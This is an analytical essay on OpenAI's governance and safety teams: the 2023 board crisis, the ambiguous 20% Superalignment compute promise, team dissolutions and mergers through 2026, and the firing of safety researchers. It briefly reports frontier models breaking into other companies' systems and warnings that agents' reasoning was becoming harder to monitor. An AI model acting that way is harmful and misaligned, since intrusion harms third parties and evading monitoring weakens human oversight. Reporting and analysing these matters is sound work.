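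WilmerHale had the most evidence, because it could compare documents with interviews from both sides. But it worked for a committee of a board that had taken over as part of the deal for Altman's return, and OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. According to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

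Schizer had no direct knowledge of the events. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume certain facts, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. On those assumptions, Schizer said, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

Some of the people involved also had money at stake. Musk runs a competing AI company, while Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. The loss of trust is nonetheless well documented, because people on different sides of the dispute describe it. It is much less certain that Altman lied on any particular occasion.

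### Why the legal power failed

The board could legally have refused to reinstate Altman. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were three of the four directors, and nobody outside the board could remove them. But if the signatories had left, the board would have controlled a company with only about 70 employees.

Employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Before the dismissal, investors had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. The timing alone cannot establish how many employees signed the letter demanding his return because of the money. Others presumably trusted him, wanted to save their work or did not want to be among the few who refused. Sutskever said he had not been concerned about losing his own equity.

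Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. Seven hundred people normally cannot resign together and continue the same work, because no other employer could provide enough jobs and chips at a few days' notice. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and could give the researchers the same compute if they joined Microsoft. It had little need to threaten to cut OpenAI off, and did not do so publicly.

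The separate effect of Microsoft's job offer is harder to judge. The offer probably persuaded some people to sign the letter, which came within a day of Nadella's announcement and mentioned Microsoft's assurance. But senior researchers had started leaving on the first day, before anyone had publicly offered them jobs, so some sort of revolt would probably have happened without the offer.

The board's silence made all of this worse. Sutskever had a reason for secrecy before the dismissal, since he expected Altman to block it. Afterwards the directors may have wanted to protect the employees who had confided in them, but giving no examples badly hurt their case. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing the dismissal as an "evil coup". Employees trying to judge the matter fairly had a detailed complaint from Altman's side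 but only a sentence about candour from the board. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, wanted evidence. Murati had supplied much of it, but she was working to bring Altman back.

The directors do not seem to have planned for the effects of the dismissal. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the old board expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

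### Can staff and investors override any board?

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for an organisation's drift towards profit against the wishes of many people in it. In a takeover, a small shareholder's decision to sell hardly affects who wins, so even a shareholder who cares about the company's social effects may as well take the higher price. If enough shareholders reason this way, a bidder who cares only about profit wins.

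OpenAI's employees were in a similar position. One signature made little difference to whether OpenAI survived, but an employee who refused to sign could end up with worthless shares and hardly any colleagues. So nearly everyone could have signed even if most valued the mission more than the money.

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued from the crisis that even inventive governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive. If he is right, a board's power to dismiss the chief executive depends on the consent of the people who supply money, chips and labour. OpenAI's documents dealt with investors by warning them that they might get nothing. The documents had no similar protection against a mass resignation, and could not have had much, because employees are free to leave.

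A board could avoid this dependence by accepting a smaller organisation. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that computing power was needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This may be true of policy work or theory, but a smaller organisation could run far fewer experiments on frontier models. It would also have no say in how its former staff trained models at Microsoft.

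Investors' money had also made the nonprofit rich. During the trial, law professors Daniel Hemel and John Coates defended the for-profit company by arguing that it had created value for the nonprofit, whose stake was by then worth about $200 billion. That is a good argument for having a commercial subsidiary, but the stake's value depends on the same staff and partners who defeated the board in 2023.

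Another view is that the structure was sound and the directors used it badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond to their concerns. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested that the directors talk to several people, including Bob McGrew, a senior research executive, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. The directors could have brought in a law firm before the dismissal, as their successors did afterwards. They could also have made sure that their interim chief executive supported them, spoken to Microsoft and published a few verified examples to support their concerns.

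These steps would have helped, but most of them would have meant telling more people about the plan. If Altman had learned of it, he could have rallied the staff before the vote, and the inquiry might have ended with Toner leaving the board instead. The directors' mistakes probably explain why the revolt was so nearly unanimous. Blaming those mistakes is a less convincing defence of the structure, because a power that works only when directors make few mistakes and their main supplier cooperates is much weaker than the one described in 2019.

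The old board's defeat was only partial. D'Angelo kept his seat, the new directors ordered an investigation, and Altman returned without a place on the board. He regained his seat in March 2024, when the directors accepted the findings of WilmerHale's investigation. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes Taylor, the new chairman, as describing a significant breakdown in trust between the old board and both Altman and Brockman.

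### What changed for alignment research

The directors have not publicly cited the compute that OpenAI had promised to the Superalignment team as a reason for the dismissal. But the outcome changed who could argue for that team's work.

Sutskever, who co-led the team, was also a director until November 2023. If executives refused to give the team chips, he could argue with them as a colleague and, in principle, take the matter to the board that supervised them. After the crisis he lost his seat and stopped his daily work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. He said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. His co-leader, Jan Leike, stayed for the time being but had never sat on the board.

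Kahn's unnamed sources disagreed about whether the team's trouble getting compute began with Sutskever's absence. Losing a powerful sponsor could easily have made refusals more common, but this is an inference from the order of events. OpenAI has published no record of requests that would let anyone compare the months before and after November 2023.

The board also lost Toner, whose work was on AI policy, and McCauley, who had been a director since 2018. In March 2024 OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Campbell said she had been concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. None of the five people who had joined since the crisis had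 worked on alignment research, though experience of running large organisations may be what the old directors needed most in November 2023.

The new board introduced an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee focused on OpenAI's mission. An alignment researcher could use the hotline to report misconduct without going through a manager. But budget decisions are rarely misconduct, so a researcher who was denied chips would still have had to persuade the executives who had refused.

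## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

OpenAI made its 20% promise in July 2023, four months before the board crisis. Kahn's sources later said the Superalignment team had received far less, while OpenAI said in 2024 that it was still keeping the promise. Both claims could be true on some readings of the original wording.

### The Superalignment plan

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out a plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. They thought such systems could arrive within the decade. The usual alignment method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on people being able to judge a model's answers.

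Leike explained the weakness of that method in an August 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. People can usually tell which of two chatbot answers is better, but they could easily miss a flaw that a more capable system had hidden in a large program. Training on their ratings might teach the system to avoid only the mistakes that people notice.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, check that it was trustworthy, and run it on a very large scale to work on aligning superintelligence. During training, AI assistants would help people judge work that is difficult to evaluate. Leike's example was an assistant that points out possible bugs in a program, because confirming one bug is much easier than finding them all. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.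 It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

A plan to automate alignment research needs far more compute once the automation works than before. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said he hoped to automate 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. After that, OpenAI could get more research done by buying more GPUs, and could use almost any number of them. Until then, the researchers would need chips mainly for experiments.

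### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort "over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the last. These are possible readings of the promise, not measurements of what the team received.

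OpenAI also did not say in its announcement how much compute it had secured, so readers could not work out how much 20% was. Leike told Wiblin that "secured" covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time and everything it had placed purchase orders for, which made the promise larger than a fifth of the machines already running.

Many readers also missed the words "to date". The South China Morning Post left them out, so its sentence could equally refer to compute that OpenAI would acquire during the four years. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described a pledge of 20% of the company's computing resources, and even Wiblin introduced his interview with Leike in similar terms. Because OpenAI's compute is growing quickly, 20% of all of it would be a far bigger commitment than 20% of what the company had in July 2023.

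OpenAI first mentioned the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, then said that the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and that it expected many teams to contribute. Leike also distinguished the team from the problem when he spoke to Filan that month, saying the compute was for "this effort", then adding "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He told Wiblin more explicitly that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". If his researchers developed a promising method, he said, another team that was better at running things on a large scale might use much of the compute.

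OpenAI said that solving the problem would include giving evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. It set no similar standard for the compute and did not promise to report how much it had delivered.

### What the team received

The six sources who told Kahn about the refused requests for chips agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn reports no measured share, so it could have been 1% or 8%. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

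Five of the sources said that access became worse after the board crisis, while the sixth said the trouble began at the start. These accounts can be reconciled, because all six said the team had never been near 20%, including in the months before the crisis. Those months covered only one or two quarterly budgets, so a slow start would not have been damning on its own. But because the team already had a shortfall, the crisis can explain only why it grew.

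Leike, who resigned in May 2024, gave the only public account by someone who had led the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point".

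Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the previous few months, that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and that the research was getting harder to do. His account supports the five sources on timing, but his complaint is milder than theirs. "Sometimes" suggests that the team got what it needed at other times, and Leike did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% promise in the posts that Fortune quoted.

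Leike may have had reason to choose his words carefully. According to Kahn, OpenAI was telling departing employees that they would forfeit their vested equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company, and the agreement let OpenAI take back the equity of anyone who signed and later criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Still, a departing manager who criticised OpenAI that month was apparently risking a good deal of money, which makes Leike's posts more credible. The risk also explains why the other sources wanted to remain anonymous, but their anonymity means readers cannot tell how much each of them saw.

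The evidence that the team did not receive 20% is therefore fairly strong. Superintelligence alignment work across OpenAI could still have received that share, because other teams could have used part of the compute for it. Leike's account makes this unlikely for the first year. He expected other teams to use large amounts once his team had methods for them to scale up, and in August 2023 he thought no existing method was ready for that.

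### OpenAI's account in 2024

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" and what steps it was taking to do so. They also asked what percentage it was giving instead if it did not plan to honour the commitment. Their wording was looser than the original promise because it left out "secured to date" and replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, a much wider category.

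OpenAI answered in similarly broad terms. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to give 20% of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years. Altman was more specific in a post on 1 August, which NDTV carried. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as the commitment it had made the previous July.

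Altman had a point about who would receive the compute, since OpenAI had said from the start that many teams would contribute. But he also changed what the compute was for. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on other risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. It described that existing work separately from the effort that would receive the 20%. A reader of the 2023 page could reasonably conclude that several teams would share the compute, but not that preventing misuse of ChatGPT would count towards the 20%.

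This change makes the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI had to test its models before release and look for abuse of its products anyway. In his post, Altman did not say how much compute OpenAI had delivered in the first year under either definition.

### How a fixed amount shrinks

Within weeks of the announcement, one of Wiblin's listeners noted that the 20% applied only to compute secured so far. OpenAI was acquiring more every year, so the amount might end up small compared with what it used to make its models more capable.

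Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute in the first year and its total triples each year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. If the promise means a fifth of the original machines for all four years, alignment researchers have 20 units every year. The promise could also mean a fixed amount of computing work, equal to a fifth of what the machines can do in the first year. The researchers would then have 20 units in total to spread over the four years, for example as 5 units a year, or as 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last.

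| Share of that year's total compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the original machines, kept for four years | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| The same 20 units, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| The same 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

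Over four years, alignment researchers would receive 800 units under the most generous reading of the promise and 20 under the least generous. Under any reading, OpenAI could say it had dedicated 20%. Even a last-minute delivery of 17 units to catch up would take less than 1% of the company's compute that year.

OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power of its data centres, roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, gave the figures as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so computing power grew faster than electrical power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly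 quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data.

A fifth of the 2023 figure is 20,000 chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, that was 5% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025, so the example in the table is slightly too favorable to OpenAI. If the promise meant only one year's use of those chips, OpenAI could have delivered all of it in a little over four days with all the computing power it had at the end of 2025.

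This result could change considerably depending on how much OpenAI had on order in July 2023, which nobody outside the company knows. If the orders already covered everything it would have by the end of 2024, a fifth would be 80,000 chips, or nearly 5% of its computing power at the end of 2025, still far below 20%. That share is probably near the upper limit.

Leike told Wiblin that the promise should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, not with capabilities research, and that the new commitment was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that". That comparison is reasonable for the summer of 2023, because a team with several times its previous compute can run experiments that it could not run before. It becomes less convincing over time. If alignment researchers need to study the newest models, and each generation takes more compute to train and run, a fixed amount of compute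 allows fewer experiments every year.

### Could the team have used so much?

OpenAI might have held compute back because the researchers could not yet use it well. With 20,000 H100-equivalents, the team of about 25 would have had 800 per person, and even very good researchers need time to think of experiments that justify so many chips. When Wiblin suggested to Leike that the team might have about the most compute per person anywhere, Leike answered that the compute was for the whole problem and that he did not think anything they had was "really ready to just be run at scale".

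So a sensible plan might have started small. OpenAI would waste money by leaving thousands of chips idle while the researchers worked out how to use them, and it could reasonably lend those chips to other teams. On this view, we can learn little from a low share in the first year, because most of the demand would come once the automated researcher worked.

But Kahn's sources said the team kept asking for more compute, which a team does not normally do when it cannot use what it has. The requests suggest that the team could have used more than it got, though not necessarily the full 20%, since a team with 2% might have been asking for 4%. Executives may also have turned down some requests because the experiments looked weak, which outsiders cannot judge without seeing them.

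If OpenAI had been waiting for the researchers to be ready, it could have recorded the unused compute and promised it for later. Kahn's sources described no such arrangement, and said the team did not know how the company would calculate the 20%. In 2023, Leike had been "pretty confident" that with a good plan his team could make a strong case even for compute beyond the 20%.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considered a more radical version of this explanation: that the team had become unnecessary, because OpenAI had either solved the problem or concluded that its models would never be dangerous enough to need the research. He rejected this because Sutskever and Leike were accomplished AI researchers who could have moved to well-paid capabilities work, at OpenAI or elsewhere, and so had no need to exaggerate the danger to protect their careers. This is a good reason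 to believe that they still thought the work was necessary, but it is little evidence of how many chips the work needed in early 2024. It remains plausible that they could not have used a full fifth at that point, though this is a much weaker explanation for the refused requests.

### How the promise lost its force

A four-year promise is easy to put off when executives divide compute every quarter. Suppose a manager in late 2023 has chips for either an alignment experiment or a product that customers are waiting for. Choosing the experiment loses revenue immediately, while choosing the product doesn't yet break the promise, because more than three years remain to make up the difference. The same reasoning works the next quarter and the one after. If OpenAI had set a schedule, such as a quarter of the total by July 2024, one of these refusals would have put it visibly behind.

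Keeping the promise appeared expensive. Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and writes that more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2023 was $2 billion on 0.2 gigawatts of compute, so a fifth of its capacity corresponded to $400 million a year. This estimate is rough because OpenAI also used some of its machines for research and could not have sold the use of every chip at the average rate. But a manager could still use such an estimate to put a dollar figure on every chip that went to alignment.

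OpenAI also did not say who had to deliver the compute. Sutskever and Leike led the team that needed it, but according to the sources, the executives who refused their requests were also responsible for other work. An executive explicitly responsible for reaching 20% would have had to oppose the refusals or explain them. Without one, the researchers had to argue for the promised compute each time they requested it.

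Sutskever's standing in the company made up for some of this until November 2023. Kahn's sources denied reports that Sutskever kept leading the team remotely after the crisis, and said he had no access to its work. Leike could still cite the published promise, but it evidently influenced the executives less than Sutskever's support had.

Outside pressure came too late to help the Superalignment team. OpenAI published no account of the compute it delivered, so its customers, investors and critics had nothing to object to while the team existed. Kahn's report appeared on 21 May 2024, after the company had dissolved the team, and the senators wrote two months after that.

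The four years end in July 2027. To check whether OpenAI has kept its original promise, outsiders would need to know how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has since used for aligning superintelligence.

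## What happens when a safety team is dissolved or merged?

After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, nobody had the main job of claiming the promised compute. The company has since dissolved two more teams, merged its safety staff into its research organisation and, according to an account it disputes, disbanded a fourth team. News reports often list these changes together, as if each had ended some safety work.

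Reports that a safety team was dissolved or merged can conflate four different events. The team can lose its name and, usually, the manager who requests staff and chips for it. Its members can move to other teams, where new managers set their priorities. They can leave the company. Or the work can stop. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a group that moves intact to a new manager may carry on much as before, and a team can keep its name after its best people have resigned. Whether the work stops matters most for alignment research, but it is also the hardest to see from outside the company.

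| Change at OpenAI | The team's name | Where staff went | Who left | The work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 (about 25 people) | Gone | Some to teams with similar projects | Both leaders and several researchers | Continued in part |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 (no reported size) | Gone | Various teams | Its leader | Economic research continued, the rest is unclear |
| Mission Alignment, by February 2026 (seven people) | Gone | Various teams | Its leader, five months later | Unclear |
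| Safety merged into research, July 2026 (no reported size) | Teams kept | Same teams, new manager | The head of safety systems | Continued |
| Preparedness, July 2026 (no reported size) | Disputed | Senior staff in existing teams took over separate risks | Nobody, as far as is known | Continued |

### Superalignment and the departures of 2024

Some of Superalignment's work continued after the team lost its name, its leaders and many of its researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024) for *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. He had resigned in April 2024 and had publicly criticized the company by then, so he had little reason to exaggerate how much of the work survived.

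He also gave the best-known estimate of the departures. He said that OpenAI had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that nearly half had left within several months, so only about 16 remained in August 2024. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

This is fairly good evidence, but it comes from one person. Kokotajlo knew the group and still had friends in it, though he had left before most of the others did. Both of his numbers are approximate, and it is unclear which jobs he counted. Goldman names ten people who left, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI. If the total of 30 is about right, those ten were about a third of the group. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but did not give a different count.

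Others repeated the estimate in broader terms. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. But Kokotajlo's figure covered only AGI safety, and Goldman noted that others at the company worked on the safety of its current models. How much the loss matters also depends on one's view of the risk. Goldman cites prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who think worries about AGI are overblown. They would presumably see a shift towards current models as sensible.

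The reasons for leaving are less certain than the number. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" and suspected that, like him, they thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them. Salib went further in Lawfare, arguing that people who think AI could be deadly would give up such a good position for reducing the danger only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work.

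A safety researcher's departure does not prove that a company has completely abandoned alignment research, because the researcher may have left for better conditions to do the same work elsewhere. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic. Their moves still reflect badly on OpenAI, but a shortage of compute or a loss of trust in managers could explain them equally well. Some of the research OpenAI lost probably continued at Anthropic.

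### Two teams that worked on readiness and the mission

The AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years and that OpenAI would move his staff to other teams. According to Meyer, the economic researchers went to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and Brundage did not say where the others would go. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* adds that some of the team's projects were to move to the Mission Alignment team.

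Brundage had lost parts of his job well before the team disappeared. According to Meyer, OpenAI hired senior policy staff who took over some of Brundage's research on near-term issues, until his job covered only how to handle a possible superhuman AGI. Work can therefore move away from a team that keeps its name, and an outsider who watches only for dissolutions will miss the change.

Brundage said he wanted fewer limits on what he could publish, and that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. OpenAI offered him funding, compute credits and early access to models for his independent work, which suggests that the company did not object to the research itself. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence.

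OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Altman announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed that the members had new roles, according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Achiam left the company in July 2026. According to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026), he had been considering leaving for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier company.

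The end of Mission Alignment was probably not the second dissolution of one research programme, although both Gizmodo and TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describe the team as the successor to Superalignment. Platformer writes that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The confusion is understandable, because OpenAI's own description, which Ropek quotes, also mentioned keeping AI systems "consistently aligned with human values". But seven people with such a broad task were more likely to advise colleagues than to run large experiments.

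If the AGI Readiness projects did move to Mission Alignment, they lost their team twice in 16 months. It is unclear whether anyone took them over the second time.

### Safety under the head of alignment

In July 2026 OpenAI changed who managed its safety teams. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced Johannes Heidecke as head of safety systems on an interim basis. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over the post in 2024 from Lilian Weng, who left to help found Thinking Machines Lab. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* explains that Jain reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen.

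The merger may well have raised the standing of alignment research. Glaese, already OpenAI's head of alignment, gained authority over the rest of safety while reporting to one of the two men who rank research projects for compute.

Nothing public shows that OpenAI made the change to get rid of inconvenient safety checks. Gizmodo, which mocks the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders, concedes that there is no direct evidence of this motive. It also suggests, more charitably, that OpenAI may have made the change because the places where a young industry needs safety checks keep changing.

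Still, reorganising can cause problems of its own. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation just as people discovered that those models had broken into other companies' systems. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, the same summer as Heidecke and Achiam. Axios reported in mid-August that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left too.

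### Does OpenAI still have a Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to work on healthcare applications. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, reported the second change that April and noted that OpenAI had not announced either man's move.

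An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Agarwal, decided which precautions a model needed. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, so the function again had its own head.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate areas such as biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

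OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement.

Both sides therefore agree that different senior people are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a Preparedness team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published the denial, and OpenAI's statement did not mention Scandinaro's move or give the number of staff. It is also unclear whether any jobs were cut, and if so how many. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts", while TNW writes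 that nobody appears to have lost a job. TNW's version fits better with existing staff having taken over the work.

The events of 2025 help explain the denial. OpenAI had already spread preparedness work over several teams by then, and it went on to appoint a new head of Preparedness, so it may well regard people under several managers as one team. But if the name can cover almost any arrangement, outsiders learn little from the fact that OpenAI still uses it. They would learn more from knowing whether anyone works mainly on preparedness, who can request a budget for it and who compares the risks across subjects. On OpenAI's account, Jain would presumably make that comparison, while also running the rest of safety systems.

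The assessments themselves continued. OpenAI's warning about Astra's hacking ability came in August, after the reported breakup.

### Inside the research organisation or outside it

Chen said publicly that the merger would let safety work influence models earlier, but the rest of his case is mainly about speed. In the memo that PYMNTS quotes, he told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". If safety staff and model developers answer to different executives, they may still be negotiating when the model is due for release.

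TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Its members may also know the models less well than the engineers who build them. In an earlier merger at OpenAI, TechCrunch reported, Chen moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shape how the company's models interact with people, into the larger Post Training team, which improves models after their initial training. Working more closely together made practical sense because the researchers' results had to go into that training anyway.

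The argument for keeping a safety team separate is that it can push back more easily if its manager isn't responsible for delivering the new model. A manager who is responsible has a reason to play down a finding that would delay the model, and an employee will hesitate to argue with the person who decides on promotions. The shorter release cycles in Chen's memo strengthen this argument, because evaluators with only days to work are more likely to need extra time.

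However, separate managers have not always secured that testing time. Meyer recounts that, according to Fortune's sources, staff had nine days to safety-test GPT-4o before its 2024 launch. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, though a company spokesperson suggested to Obsolete that this description was not very fair. Both reports concern the period before the 2026 merger, so whatever independence safety staff had then did not prevent short testing periods.

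A safety team's resources may depend as much on its leader's influence as on its reporting line, so a separate team with a weak leader could easily get less than a merged team with a strong one. An unnamed former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one person's opinion, but it resembles what Kahn's sources said about Sutskever and the Superalignment team's compute.

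The right reporting structure also depends on what a team does. Alignment researchers try to change how colleagues train a model, so working beside those colleagues helps. Evaluators judge whether a finished model is too dangerous to release, and they benefit from a manager who loses nothing if the launch is delayed. Heidecke was responsible for both model alignment and preparedness evaluations. Chen's argument about earlier influence is a good reason to put the alignment researchers under Glaese, but a weaker reason to put the evaluators there.

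To tell which side is right about the merger, outsiders would need to know what objections safety staff raised, how long before launch they raised them, what changed as a result and how often a manager overruled them. Counting delayed launches would not be enough, because fewer launches slip whether safety staff catch problems early or the merger silences them. Successful integration should produce earlier objections and more changes to training. If the merger has weakened safety staff, managers should overrule more of their objections, or staff should raise fewer while users and outside testers find more problems after release.

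OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, only weeks after the merger, so the merged organisation can evidently accept a delay. But, as TNW points out, OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The slowdown also followed the Hugging Face incident, which would have put the company's leaders under pressure to act whoever safety staff reported to. A costly delay that safety staff obtained without a public incident would be stronger evidence of their influence.

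### The dismissals of October 2026

Staff also have to feel able to object, whoever their manager is. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment teams, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The teams kept their names and their work, so a list of dissolved teams would not include this case.

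Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

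OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement carried by the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The statement did not describe what the three had done, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three warned that their dismissal was making former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI acted fairly, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke may avoid all contact with outside researchers.

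Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. By mid-November it had not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

Embedded assessors could provide some of the independence that a merged safety team lacks, because Chen does not manage them. OpenAI's protocols for them cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. But the programme is a pilot, and it is too early to know whether an assessor's objection would change anything.

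### What OpenAI published after each change

Publications are a rough check on whether the work stopped. They appear with a delay, so a paper published after a team is dissolved or merged may report earlier experiments. OpenAI may also withhold results. Brundage complained of increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over which research was considered appropriate to publish. Fewer papers could therefore mean either less research or more caution about publishing it.

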